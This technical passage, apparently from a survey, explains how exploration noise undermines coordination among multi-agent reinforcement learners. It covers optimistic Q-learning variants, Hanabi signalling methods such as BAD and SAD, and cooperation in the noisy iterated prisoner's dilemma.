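Optimistic learning, which ignores low rewards, works only if teammates' actions cause them. Kapetanakis and Kudenko designed a variant of the climbing game in which (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic agent values (b, b) at 14, more than the 11 it gets from (a, a). Distributed Q-learning found the best outcome in only 7 per cent of trials.

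In a harder variant, each pair of actions gives one of two rewards at random. Matching actions give 12 or 10 for (a, a), 14 or 0 for (b, b), and 10 or 0 for (c, c). Mixing a with b gives 5 or −65, a with c gives 8 or −8, and b with c gives 12 or 0. Both agents still do best on average at (a, a). The table shows agent 1's estimates against a random partner, with the hysteretic values calculated as above.

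| Learner | Payoffs | Estimate for a | Estimate for b | Estimate for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | Fixed | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| Hysteretic | Fixed | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Distributed | Fixed | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain Q-learning | All random | −6.3 | −5.7 | 3.7 |
| Hysteretic | All random | 7.0 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Distributed | All random | 12 | 14 | 12 |

Both forms of optimism rank a first when the payoffs are fixed, but neither does when they are random. The hysteretic learner then reverses the correct ranking, because it gives little weight both to the penalties that make a look worse than it is and to the zero payoffs that make b and c poor choices.

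Recursive FMQ tries to work out how much optimism is justified. For each action it keeps an ordinary average Q, the highest reward so far Q_max, and a running estimate F of how often the action earns that highest reward. It then ranks actions by

$$E(a)=(1-F)\,Q(a)+F\,Q_{\max}(a)$$

If the payoff of (b, b) is 14 or 0, a pair that settles there has an F of about 0.5 and an average of about 7, so E is about 10.5. At (a, a) the agents always get 11, F approaches 1, and E approaches 11. The margin is thin, but it was enough in the survey's trials:

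| Algorithm | Fixed payoffs | Only (b, b) random | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ also performed best in larger teams. In a five-agent version of the penalty game with random payoffs, it reached the best outcome in 94 per cent of trials, compared with 56 per cent for hysteretic learners and 10 per cent for plain Q-learning. But recursive FMQ only works in games with a single state, which rules out most practical tasks.

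Lenient learners change their degree of optimism over time. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, reason that early low rewards mostly come from teammates' poor choices, while later ones are more informative because the teammates have settled down. Their algorithm gives every action its own temperature T, which starts at 500 and shrinks by half a per cent each time the agent picks that action. Rewards above the current estimate always count. A lower reward counts with probability

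$$0.01+2.5^{-2T}$$

This is about 1 per cent after 1,000 uses of an action, 17 per cent after 1,240 and 62 per cent after 1,500. The agent therefore stays lenient for a long time, then becomes less lenient quite quickly.

Giving each action its own temperature is useful when payoffs are random. In an example run, both agents first believed that b was worth 14 and kept choosing it. This cooled b's temperature, the zeros began to count, and the estimate fell towards the true average. The agents had used a much less, so they were still lenient about its penalties and moved to it next. Over 10,000 runs of 7,500 rounds, the learners reached (a, a) in 99 per cent of runs with fixed payoffs and 93.5 per cent with random ones. (The random game differed slightly from the survey's, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 58 per cent for recursive FMQ.)

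Outside matrix games, optimism can help agents find good policies but also lead to more penalties, because an agent that ignores penalties while learning doesn't learn to avoid them. In the survey's task with two predators, the team lost 50 points whenever the predators collided or one of them attacked the prey without support. Distributed Q-learning made about 25 captures per trial and hysteretic Q-learning about 40, while plain Q-learning made the fewest. Over the last 1,000 trials, however, the distributed learners received 6,109 penalties, the hysteretic ones 3,333 and the plain ones 2,325.

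All of these algorithms try to filter out exploration noise after it has reached the reward. CLEAN rewards instead keep exploratory actions from affecting teammates' rewards.

### Do deep multi-agent methods still have this problem?

Modern methods replace the table of values with neural networks and often use centralised training. Value decomposition, a popular example, learns one value per action for each agent during training and combines these into an estimate for the whole team. QMIX, a widely used version, requires that raising any agent's individual value never lowers the team's estimate, so at deployment each agent can pick the action with its own highest value.

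Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested QMIX on a game with three actions. It pays 8 if both agents choose the first action, −12 if only one of them does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX estimated the best outcome at −7.76 and gave the same estimate to the four outcomes that pay −12. That is close to the average of those five payoffs, (8 − 4 × 12)/5 = −8. In effect, QMIX averaged the best outcome with failed attempts to reach it, much as a plain independent learner does.

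Researchers usually blame the restriction on how QMIX combines values, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that exploration is also responsible. The network fits each joint action in proportion to how often it occurs during training, and independent random exploration produces the best combination far less often than the failed ones. They added a second network that mostly tracks high returns, and had agents draw their exploratory actions from it rather than uniformly. The estimate for the best outcome rose to 7.8. The estimates for the safe outcomes, whose true value is 0, fell to about −6.4, probably because the agents had almost stopped trying them. The agents would choose correctly in this game, but they would misjudge the value of their alternatives. Random rewards could also mislead the second network and misdirect exploration, but the main network would still learn from both low and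 high returns.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives optimism a firmer mathematical basis by treating it as a preference for risky options, and derives learning rules that give exponentially more weight to high returns. In a small grid where a partner's slip near the best location brings a 10-point penalty, ordinary learners mostly settled at a safer spot, while the risk-seeking ones went to the best location. The advantage was much smaller on a task where two agents balance a ball on a table. The best risk-seeking version averaged 169.2 over ten runs, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic and 167.1 for plain Q-learning, and these gaps are no larger than the typical variation between runs. The version that agents can learn from their own samples also assumes a deterministic environment, so it shares the main limitation of distributed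 Q-learning.

Other recent work treats the problem as unsolved. *QSIM* (2026) and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still use the climbing game as a test, and *QSIM* notes that many algorithms either fail to stabilise at the best outcome or stop at a safer one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a central controller issuing joint actions can reach the optimum directly, but that this doesn't show that agents choosing separately will. In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), independent learners settled too early on mediocre policies and later got worse, although the study didn't separate exploration from other causes of changing behaviour.

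Storing values for joint actions also has limits. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) compared ways of training predators on small grids. Choosing the joint action with the highest estimated value helped on a 5×5 grid with faster prey, where the predators had tried most combinations. On an 8×8 grid it slowed them down, because combinations they had never tried had the highest estimates. Joint values keep a teammate's bad actions from lowering the estimate for a good combination, but the team has to explore far more combinations.

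An older experiment suggests that it also matters whether agents can see one another's choices before acting. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) turned the climbing game into a task for two simulated firefighters. Each picks up an explosive, an extinguisher or a blanket (corresponding to a, b and c) and can't change it afterwards. In one layout the agents could watch each other choose, and in the other they chose alone. Mildly optimistic hysteretic learners reached the best outcome in many runs when they could see each other, but in only two when they couldn't. A new method that discards episodes with unusually low returns did well in both layouts.

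The climbing game shows why seeing the partner's choice helps. If agent 2 sees agent 1's action and gives the best reply, agent 1 earns 11 from a, 7 from b and 5 from c, the same values that distributed Q-learning gets by ignoring bad results. Even if agent 2 explores at ε = 0.1, agent 1 averages 9.3, 5.7 and 4.7, so it can learn from ordinary averages that a is best.

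## How exploration blurs the information that actions carry

The simulated firefighters who could watch each other only needed to see which object a teammate had picked up. An observer can often learn more from an action, because the agent that took it knew something the observer doesn't. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, give the example of a driver who comes up behind a row of stopped cars. The driver can't see a pedestrian, but the other drivers presumably had a reason to stop, so somebody is probably crossing. If drivers sometimes stopped at random, a row of stopped cars would be weaker evidence of a pedestrian. Exploration weakens evidence in the same way in any team whose members must infer hidden facts from one another's actions.

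### Hanabi

Much of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. Each player holds five cards in a two- or three-player game and four in a larger one.

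On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A played card goes onto its stack if it is the next one needed. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. To give a hint, the player uses up one of eight information tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack returns a token. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one more turn after the deck runs out.

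Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes that some deck orders make that score impossible. Published scores use one of two rules, which *The Convention Gap* (2026) calls strict and partial. A team that loses its third life gets zero under strict scoring but keeps its points under partial scoring.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it wants to play. Players therefore also consider why a teammate gave a particular hint. Suppose a player learns that exactly one of their cards is red while the red stack is still empty. The hint doesn't reveal the card's rank, but a teammate who can see the card would be unlikely to use a hint token on it unless it was useful now, so the player can infer that it is a red 1 and play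 it.

Experienced players extend this with a move called the finesse. Suppose the white stack needs a 2 and the red stack needs a 1. Player A tells player C, who holds the red 2, that this card is a 2. C will probably take it for the white 2 and try to play it. Player B, who moves before C, sees that this would be a mistake and wonders why A would cause it. The sensible explanation is that B holds the red 1, probably as the newest card, and should play it first. Both cards then get played for a single hint token. But if A sometimes gives hints at random, this hint may be one of them, so it is riskier for B to play an unknown card.

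### The observer's update

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much exploration weakens such inferences. Let h be one possible version of the hidden facts, and B(h) the probability the observer gives it before the move. The actor sees the facts and has a greedy action u\*(h) for each version. If the actor uses epsilon-greedy with |A| actions, an observer who knows its policy and sees it take action u applies Bayes' rule:

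$$B'(h)=\frac{\big((1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[u^*(h)=u]+\varepsilon/|A|\big)\,B(h)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,q+\varepsilon/|A|},\qquad q=\sum_{h'}\mathbf{1}[u^*(h')=u]\,B(h')$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 if u is the greedy action under h and 0 otherwise, so the large bracket is the epsilon-greedy probability of u. The sum q is the probability, before the move, that u would be the greedy action. Without exploration, the observer can rule out every version of the facts in which the actor would have done something else. The term ε/|A| is the same for every version, so it rules out nothing. Separating the two parts gives

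$$B'(h)=w\,B(h)+(1-w)\,B_{\text{filtered}}(h),\qquad w=\frac{\varepsilon/|A|}{(1-\varepsilon)\,q+\varepsilon/|A|}$$

The observer's new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the filtered belief, which is what the observer would conclude at ε = 0. The old belief has weight w, the probability that the action came from the random draw. At ε = 1, w is also 1, so the observer learns nothing from the action.

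Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting any of five colours or five ranks. Suppose the players use a hint of "red" only to signal that the partner's newest card is playable, and the partner gives this a probability of 5 per cent beforehand. At ε = 0, the hint raises the belief to 100 per cent. At ε = 0.1, the actor gives the hint with probability 0.905 if the card is playable and 0.005 if it isn't, so the belief becomes

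$$\frac{0.05\times 0.905}{0.05\times 0.905+0.95\times 0.005}=0.905$$

or about 90 per cent. At ε = 0.5 it is only about 53 per cent.

Exploration blurs rare signals most. At ε = 0.1, the hint multiplies the observer's odds by 0.905/0.005 = 181 regardless of prior belief, but the odds of a rare fact start so low that this may not be enough to convince the observer. The table gives the belief after one hint.

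| Probability before the hint | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |
| 5% | 99% | 90% | 53% |
| 1% | 95% | 65% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 66% | 15% | 2% |

Random draws produce every action equally often, even those the greedy policy rarely uses. When a fact has a probability of 0.1 per cent and ε = 0.1, random hints outnumber deliberate ones by more than five to one. A finesse depends on an unusual combination of cards, so it is closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

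Having fewer actions makes this worse, because each action then receives a larger share of the random draws. With five actions instead of 20, the belief rises from 5 per cent to only 71 per cent at ε = 0.1. Repeating the signal can raise it much further. Two hints raise the belief in a fact from 1 per cent to 99.7 per cent, but the second hint uses another turn and another token.

These figures are for an observer who computes the update exactly. Hu and Foerster treat the beliefs from an exact update as an upper limit on what a neural network could infer from the same actions.

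### Why useful signals may never develop

In training, a weak belief also changes what the partner learns to do. Suppose that acting on a hint gains one point if the fact is true and loses three if it is false. The partner should then act only if its belief in the fact is above 75 per cent. For the 1 per cent fact at ε = 0.1, that belief is 65 per cent, so the partner does better to ignore the hint. The sender then gains nothing from hinting and has no reason to continue. The pair may never develop a convention that would work perfectly once exploration stopped.

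Bard and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which players don't try to communicate and they ignore their teammates' signals. This is an equilibrium because nobody gains from sending a signal that others ignore or from attending to actions that carry no message.

They also argue that an agent exploring one action at a time misjudges new signals. The value of a hint depends on how the partner interprets it, which depends on all the other situations in which the sender would give the same hint. If an agent tries "red" in a new situation, its partner still responds to the old meaning. The poor result then counts against the new use, even if the team would score more once both players had switched. As in the climbing game, the better outcome requires both agents to change together, so an agent exploring alone mostly gets poor results.

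Among the agents Bard and colleagues tested, Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning, largely avoided the noise because its exploration rate ε fell to zero within the first 1,000 training steps. Hu and Foerster see this early end to exploration as a stopgap, used for lack of a method that deals with the noise. Rainbow averaged 20.64 points with two players and 15.26 with five. WTFWThat, a hand-written program that packs information for all teammates into each hint, averaged 24.89 with five. Lack of exploration is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Rainbow also had no memory beyond the last action and fairly little training.

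### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Exploration requires a policy with high entropy, while communication requires one with low entropy. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this conflict by drawing whole plans at random instead of single actions. Their term for such a plan is a deterministic partial policy. It works like a table that lists one action for each private observation the acting player might have. In Hanabi, the private observation is the partner's hand. With the Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, a turn goes as follows:

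1. Every player computes the public belief, which gives the probability of each possible set of hidden cards based only on what all players know. They all arrive at the same result.
2. A neural network takes this belief and the visible state of the game, and gives action probabilities for every private observation the acting player might have.
3. The players turn these probabilities into a table by drawing one action for each private observation. They use a random seed that they shared before the game, so they all draw the same table.
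4. The acting player looks up the cards they actually see and takes the action listed for them.
5. The players rule out every set of cards for which the table lists a different action. This gives the next public belief.

Because the players know the table, the update in the last step is the filter an observer would apply at ε = 0. Exploration is still random, but the shared seed makes it known to teammates.

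Suppose a hidden fact is either true or false, and the actor can hint "red" or "blue". If the actor picks a hint at random, the partner learns nothing. Suppose instead that the players draw a random table that lists one hint for each case, and the partner knows which table applies. Two of the four possible tables list different hints for true and false, so the partner learns the fact with certainty. The partner learns nothing from the other two, which list the same hint for both cases. With 20 actions instead of two, 95 per cent of random tables distinguish the cases, so even completely random exploration would reveal the fact most of the time. The partner also knows the new meaning of a hint as soon as the actor tries it, which removes much of the difficulty with exploring alone.

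BAD requires a lot of computation. A two-player game can start with any of about 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands, far too many to compute an exact probability distribution over them. BAD instead keeps a separate distribution for each card and estimates the update from samples, using 3,000 hands in training and 20,000 in the final test. Hu and Foerster also object that BAD relies on expert knowledge of the game and on information that all players share.

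After 16.3 billion training steps, the best BAD agent averaged 24.17 points in two-player Hanabi under partial scoring, or 23.92 under strict scoring, and got a perfect score in 58.6 per cent of games. The better of two recurrent networks (networks with a memory of earlier steps) without the Bayesian update averaged 23.92 under partial scoring and got a perfect score in 47.5 per cent of games. The update therefore raised the average by about a quarter of a point and the share of perfect games by about 11 percentage points.

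The agents had developed conventions. When one hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card next in over 80 per cent of cases. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of the information came from such conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

### The Simplified Action Decoder

Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, keeps ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration but prevents it from affecting what teammates infer. On each training turn, the acting agent works out its greedy action and also makes its usual epsilon-greedy draw. The game executes the drawn action, so the agent still discovers what exploratory actions lead to. At the next step, its teammates see the executed action and also receive the greedy action, g, as an extra input. If they base their inference on g, the update is

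$$B'(h)=\frac{\mathbf{1}[u^*(h)=g]\,B(h)}{\sum_{h'}\mathbf{1}[u^*(h')=g]\,B(h')}$$

and ε no longer appears in it. Suppose the partner's newest card is playable, so the actor's greedy action is to hint "red", but the random draw makes it discard a card instead. The partner sees the discard, which it needs to know about because it changed the game. It also sees that the greedy action was "red", and can infer with certainty that its newest card is playable. SAD doesn't compute this belief explicitly, as BAD does. A recurrent network learns to extract the information from the sequence of observations and actions.

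At deployment, agents can no longer pass each other their greedy actions. SAD sets ε to 0, so the executed action is the greedy one, and each agent uses the action it observes as the extra input.

The method therefore needs centralised training. A robot that learns alongside a person or another company's robot usually has no way to show them the action it would have taken.

It also requires zero exploration at deployment, because the network has learned to treat the extra input as free of noise, and exploration would sometimes put a random action there. With 20 actions and ε = 0.1, a partner that received the signal for the fact with a 1 per cent prior would be certain of it, although the correct belief is 65 per cent. An agent trained with ordinary exploration would have learned to be less certain.

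Hu and Foerster first tested the idea on a small game from the BAD experiments. Two players each receive one of two cards and see only their own. Player 1 picks one of three actions, and player 2 sees that action before picking its own. If both always pick the second action, they score 8 whatever the cards. They can score 10 every time only if player 1 reveals its card through its action. Independent Q-learners averaged about 9.5 points. When the learners also received the greedy action, they averaged 9.97 over 100 runs. Nothing else had changed, so exploration noise seems to account for almost all of the half-point shortfall.

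The gains in Hanabi were less consistent. Hu and Foerster built SAD on VDN, a value decomposition method that adds up the agents' values, so the difference between VDN and SAD shows the effect of the greedy-action input. The table gives averages over 13 training runs under strict scoring, with the standard error after each ±.

| Players | Independent Q-learning | VDN | SAD | Perfect games, VDN | Perfect games, SAD |
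|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 ± 0.04 | 23.83 ± 0.03 | 23.87 ± 0.03 | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 3 | 23.02 ± 0.10 | 23.71 ± 0.06 | 23.69 ± 0.05 | 41.2% | 41.1% |
| 4 | 21.99 ± 0.09 | 23.03 ± 0.15 | 23.27 ± 0.16 | 23.6% | 29.4% |
| 5 | 20.60 ± 0.11 | 21.18 ± 0.12 | 22.06 ± 0.23 | 2.3% | 7.2% |

SAD gained 0.88 points with five players, more than three times the standard error of the difference, but nothing with three. The average gains with two and four players, 0.04 and 0.24 points, are about as large as their standard errors, so chance could explain them. Hu and Foerster count these as improvements when they also consider the share of perfect games.

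The exploration schedule may explain why the differences are so small. The experiments collected data from 80 parallel processes, each with its own ε, from 0.1 down to nearly zero. Under the formula that set these values, only 12 of the 80 processes used an ε above 0.01. Most of the training data therefore contained little exploration noise, and SAD could improve only the rest.

Hu and Foerster also tried training the network to predict hidden properties of the game. This raised the two-player results but lowered the average with three, four and five players. The best of the 13 two-player runs reached 24.08 points, compared with 23.92 for BAD, which was at a disadvantage here because it was trained for partial scoring.

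### Learned play since then

Later agents have matched or beaten SAD without seeing greedy actions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tested two versions of PPO on Hanabi. In one of them, MAPPO, the value network receives every hand during training, while the policy network receives only what the player would see. MAPPO averaged 23.89, 23.77, 23.57 and 23.04 points with two, three, four and five players. It scored slightly higher than SAD with two to four players and almost a full point higher with five.

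MAPPO's policy is also random during training, so its teammates have to interpret noisy actions too, but how its randomness differs from epsilon-greedy's probably matters. Epsilon-greedy gives every action a probability of at least ε/|A| in every situation, including a hint that would mislead the partner. A policy that learns its action probabilities, as MAPPO's does, can make that hint extremely rare while remaining random where the choice matters less.

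By late 2025, simple methods had come close to the maximum. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents with independent PPO and a small entropy bonus, then had them play greedily. The agents averaged 24.51, 24.76, 24.59 and 24.09 points with two, three, four and five players. The hand-written program WTFWThat averages 24.20, 24.83 and 24.89 with three, four and five players, so it is still ahead with four and five. Multiplying the entropy bonus by five lowered the agents' two-player average only to 24.48, so the signals they learned with noisier partners still worked once the noise was gone.

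That isn't guaranteed in other tasks. Forkel and colleagues also studied a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can give up 8 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so showing the animal yields 2 points if Bob always guesses correctly. If he is correct with probability p, it yields 20p − 18 points on average, which is better than ending the game only if p is above 95 per cent. With a high entropy bonus, Bob guessed too randomly to reach that accuracy, and Alice learned to end the game. Making the agents greedy after training didn't help, because Alice's greedy action was by then to end the game.

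All these Hanabi scores come from self-play, where agents play with the partners they trained with. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, still describe coordination with people as an open problem. More general agents score lower. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, trained a single agent for every number of players, using text descriptions of the game. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, report that this agent scores 20 or more in self-play with two to four players and about 18 with five.

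In their 2026 comparison, Ramesh and colleagues also tested 17 large language models on Hanabi. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points under partial scoring, while experienced people score roughly 18 to 23. Sudhakar and colleagues had found that GPT-4 scored no more than 3 or 4 points, so language models have improved quickly. The strongest models in the comparison, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the newest. The language models hadn't learned Hanabi by exploring alongside teammates, so exploration noise is unlikely to explain why they score lower than experienced people.

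## How exploration damages reciprocity and trust

Hanabi players share one score, so none of them gains by failing to cooperate. When each agent has its own reward, it may cooperate only because it expects something in return. Some partners respond to what an agent has already done, returning its favours and punishing its defections, while others rely on a forecast of what it will do, as an employer does before hiring someone. Exploration causes problems with both kinds of partner.

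### Tit-for-tat with random moves

The standard model of reciprocity is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect earn 1 point each, less than the 3 each would earn if both cooperated. Repeating the game makes cooperation possible because a player can punish a defection in later rounds. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round if neither ever makes a random move.

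Now suppose each move flips to its opposite with a small probability e. For an epsilon-greedy agent with two actions, e = ε/2, so ε = 0.1 flips 5 per cent of moves. If A defects by accident, B copies the defection in the next round while A cooperates, and A copies B's defection in the round after. The two take turns earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 each, until another random move either restores cooperation or starts a run of mutual defection, which earns them 1 each.

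To find the long-run average, it helps to follow who copies whom. A's first move determines B's second, which determines A's third, and so on. B's first move starts a separate chain of the same kind. Each link copies the one before it but flips with probability e, so the probability that a move in round t is cooperative is

$$c_t=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2e)^t$$

This approaches one half for any e between 0 and 1. The two moves in a given round belong to different chains, so they are independent, and in the long run each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. Each player then earns

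$$\frac{3+0+5+1}{4}=2.25$$

A lower flip rate only delays the decline. At 5 per cent, cooperation falls to 67 per cent by round 10 and 52 per cent by round 30. At 0.5 per cent, cooperation takes about ten times as many rounds to fall as far.

### Forgiveness and what it costs

A player can stop the echo by sometimes letting a defection pass. Suppose each player responds to cooperation with cooperation, and to a defection with cooperation with probability g. Each intended move still flips with probability e. In the long run, the share of cooperative moves c must satisfy

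$$c=e+(1-2e)\big[c+g(1-c)\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{e+(1-2e)g}{1-(1-2e)(1-g)}$$

With e = 0.05 and g = 1/3, this gives 0.35/0.40, or 87.5 per cent. The average payoff rises from 2.25 to 2.86.

Nowak and Sigmund studied this strategy, generous tit-for-tat, in 1992. According to the evolution website Frozen Evolution, it forgives about 30 per cent of defections. If it forgave many more, its partner could gain by defecting. Without noise, a partner that defects once gains 2 points in that round. If it then goes back to cooperating, it loses 3 points in the next round unless the defection is forgiven, which happens with probability g. On average, the partner therefore gains by defecting if 2 is greater than 3(1 − g), or g is above 1/3. Noise lowers this limit because some of the punishment would have happened anyway. At a flip rate of 5 per cent, the limit is about 0.29.

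A player with g = 1/3 is therefore slightly too generous at this flip rate. A partner that tries to defect in every other round earns 2.90, slightly more than the 2.86 it would earn by playing the same generous strategy, and the generous player's payoff drops to 2.15. A partner that always tries to defect earns 2.45 from the generous player but only 1.33 from a strict tit-for-tat player. In *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, Timmermans (2021) describes the same conflict more generally: the strategies that do best under noise forgive as much as possible, which makes them easier to exploit. Raising the payoff for cooperation reduces this conflict.

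Generosity also has trouble getting started in a population of defectors. Discover magazine describes evolutionary simulations in which generous players couldn't establish themselves without help from less generous ones, who then disappeared.

Other strategies handle accidents differently. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or a 0. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, receive a payoff of 1, and return to cooperation. Later work on learning agents defines a grim player as one that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. The table gives the long-run share of cooperative moves when two players with the same strategy meet.

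| Flip rate | Tit-for-tat | Generous, g = 1/3 | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 97% | 97% | 1% |
| 5% | 50% | 88% | 86% | 7% |
| 10% | 50% | 79% | 76% | 14% |
| 25% | 50% | 63% | 56% | 31% |

Grim players lose cooperation at the first flip and regain it only when both flip to cooperation in the same round. At a flip rate of 5 per cent, that takes about 400 rounds on average. Their cooperation rises with the flip rate because most of their cooperative moves are random.

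*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared three remedies for noise in tournaments, simulated ecologies and theoretical analysis. The noise was random errors in carrying out a choice, which is also how an exploratory move looks to a partner. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster, without the risk of exploitation. A contrite player that defects by accident accepts the punishment and doesn't retaliate. Each player then loses only one point, earning 5 in one round and 0 in the other instead of 3 in both.

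Contrition suits exploring agents because an agent knows which of its own moves were exploratory. But it can't correct errors of perception. If B mistakes A's cooperation for a defection, A has nothing to be contrite about and sees B's punishment as an unprovoked attack.

Wu and Axelrod found that Pavlov was not robust. With these payoffs, a player that always defects against Pavlov alternates between earning 5 and 1, for an average of 3, as much as a cooperator would get. But in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund had earlier found Pavlov unexpectedly successful in mixed populations that evolved by mutation and selection. A strategy's success probably depends largely on its opponents.

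### Agents that learn to reciprocate

These strategies are fixed rules. A learning agent has to discover one of them, and exploration affects both what it discovers and whether the result lasts.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two epsilon-greedy learners that remember only the last round and use Expected SARSA, a variant of SARSA that averages over the agent's possible next actions. Only three strategies can be stable when two such learners play each other: always defecting, grim, and win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat is not stable because a patient learner stops retaliating. After a tit-for-tat partner defects by accident, an agent that retaliates starts the alternation that averages 2.5 per round, while an agent that keeps cooperating goes back to earning 3.

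Always defecting is stable at every setting. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if the agents care enough about future rewards. Barfuss and Meylahn rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0. With T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector, the discount factor must satisfy

$$\gamma>\frac{2(T-1)+\varepsilon(1-S-T)}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}$$

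Exploration makes a partner's future cooperation less certain, so agents have to value the future more for cooperation to be worthwhile. In one of the two games studied in detail (T = 1.5, S = −0.2), the discount factor γ must be above 0.50 without exploration, 0.60 at an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, 0.73 at ε = 0.2 and 0.93 at ε = 0.3. When ε is above about 0.33, no discount factor is high enough.

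The classic payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become T = 2 and S = −0.5 on this scale. The condition then requires γ to be at least 1, which rules out robust cooperation between such learners at any exploration rate. The game with T = 1.5 corresponds to payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.6, so the temptation to defect is considerably weaker. The encouraging results that follow apply to games with this weaker temptation.

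Even a stable strategy is useful only if agents find it. Barfuss and Meylahn removed randomness from the learning updates by replacing each one with its average. Starting from random initial estimates, at most 40 to 50 per cent of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift, and only when both the learning rate and ε were below about 0.1. Outside that range, more than half ended in permanent defection. When agents instead learned from sampled batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds at ε = 0.1, the cooperative share rose to over 80 per cent.

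Barfuss and Meylahn attribute the increase to fluctuations in the learning process, which they distinguish from exploration. In this game, though, the two are closely connected. The rules and the agents' greedy actions are deterministic, so after the random start, exploratory draws are the only source of chance. Averaging keeps the typical effect of exploration but removes the fluctuations. The fluctuations seem to help because they move pairs out of defection more easily than out of cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn offer this as a hypothesis and say that a formal treatment of the fluctuations is still missing.

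The benefit has limits. At ε = 0.3, few pairs cooperated even where the formula allows cooperation, and at ε = 0.03 they learned more slowly than at intermediate rates. Learning took on the order of 100,000 rounds in batches and about a million when agents updated after every round. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that an influential early study by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation between two learners because its runs were too short and included too little exploration. A simulator can run a million rounds, but few people would tolerate even a hundred defections while an agent learned to reciprocate.

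More recent work finds that cooperation depends heavily on the learning settings. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps how two Q-learners behave at different learning rates and discount factors, with separate regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and complete defection. It also reports a study of players on networks in which moderate greediness produced the most cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) links cooperation to valuing the future, in line with the condition on γ.

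Barfuss and Meylahn left open whether their results extend to softmax exploration. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes transient cooperation, oscillations, and metastability, in which a pattern lasts a long time before changing, among learners that explore this way. An agent that has watched such a pair cooperate for thousands of rounds could still be wrong to expect the cooperation to continue.

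### When a partner acts on a forecast

An employer, a lender or another driver often has to decide before the agent acts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses a job interview to show how exploration can mislead an agent in such cases.

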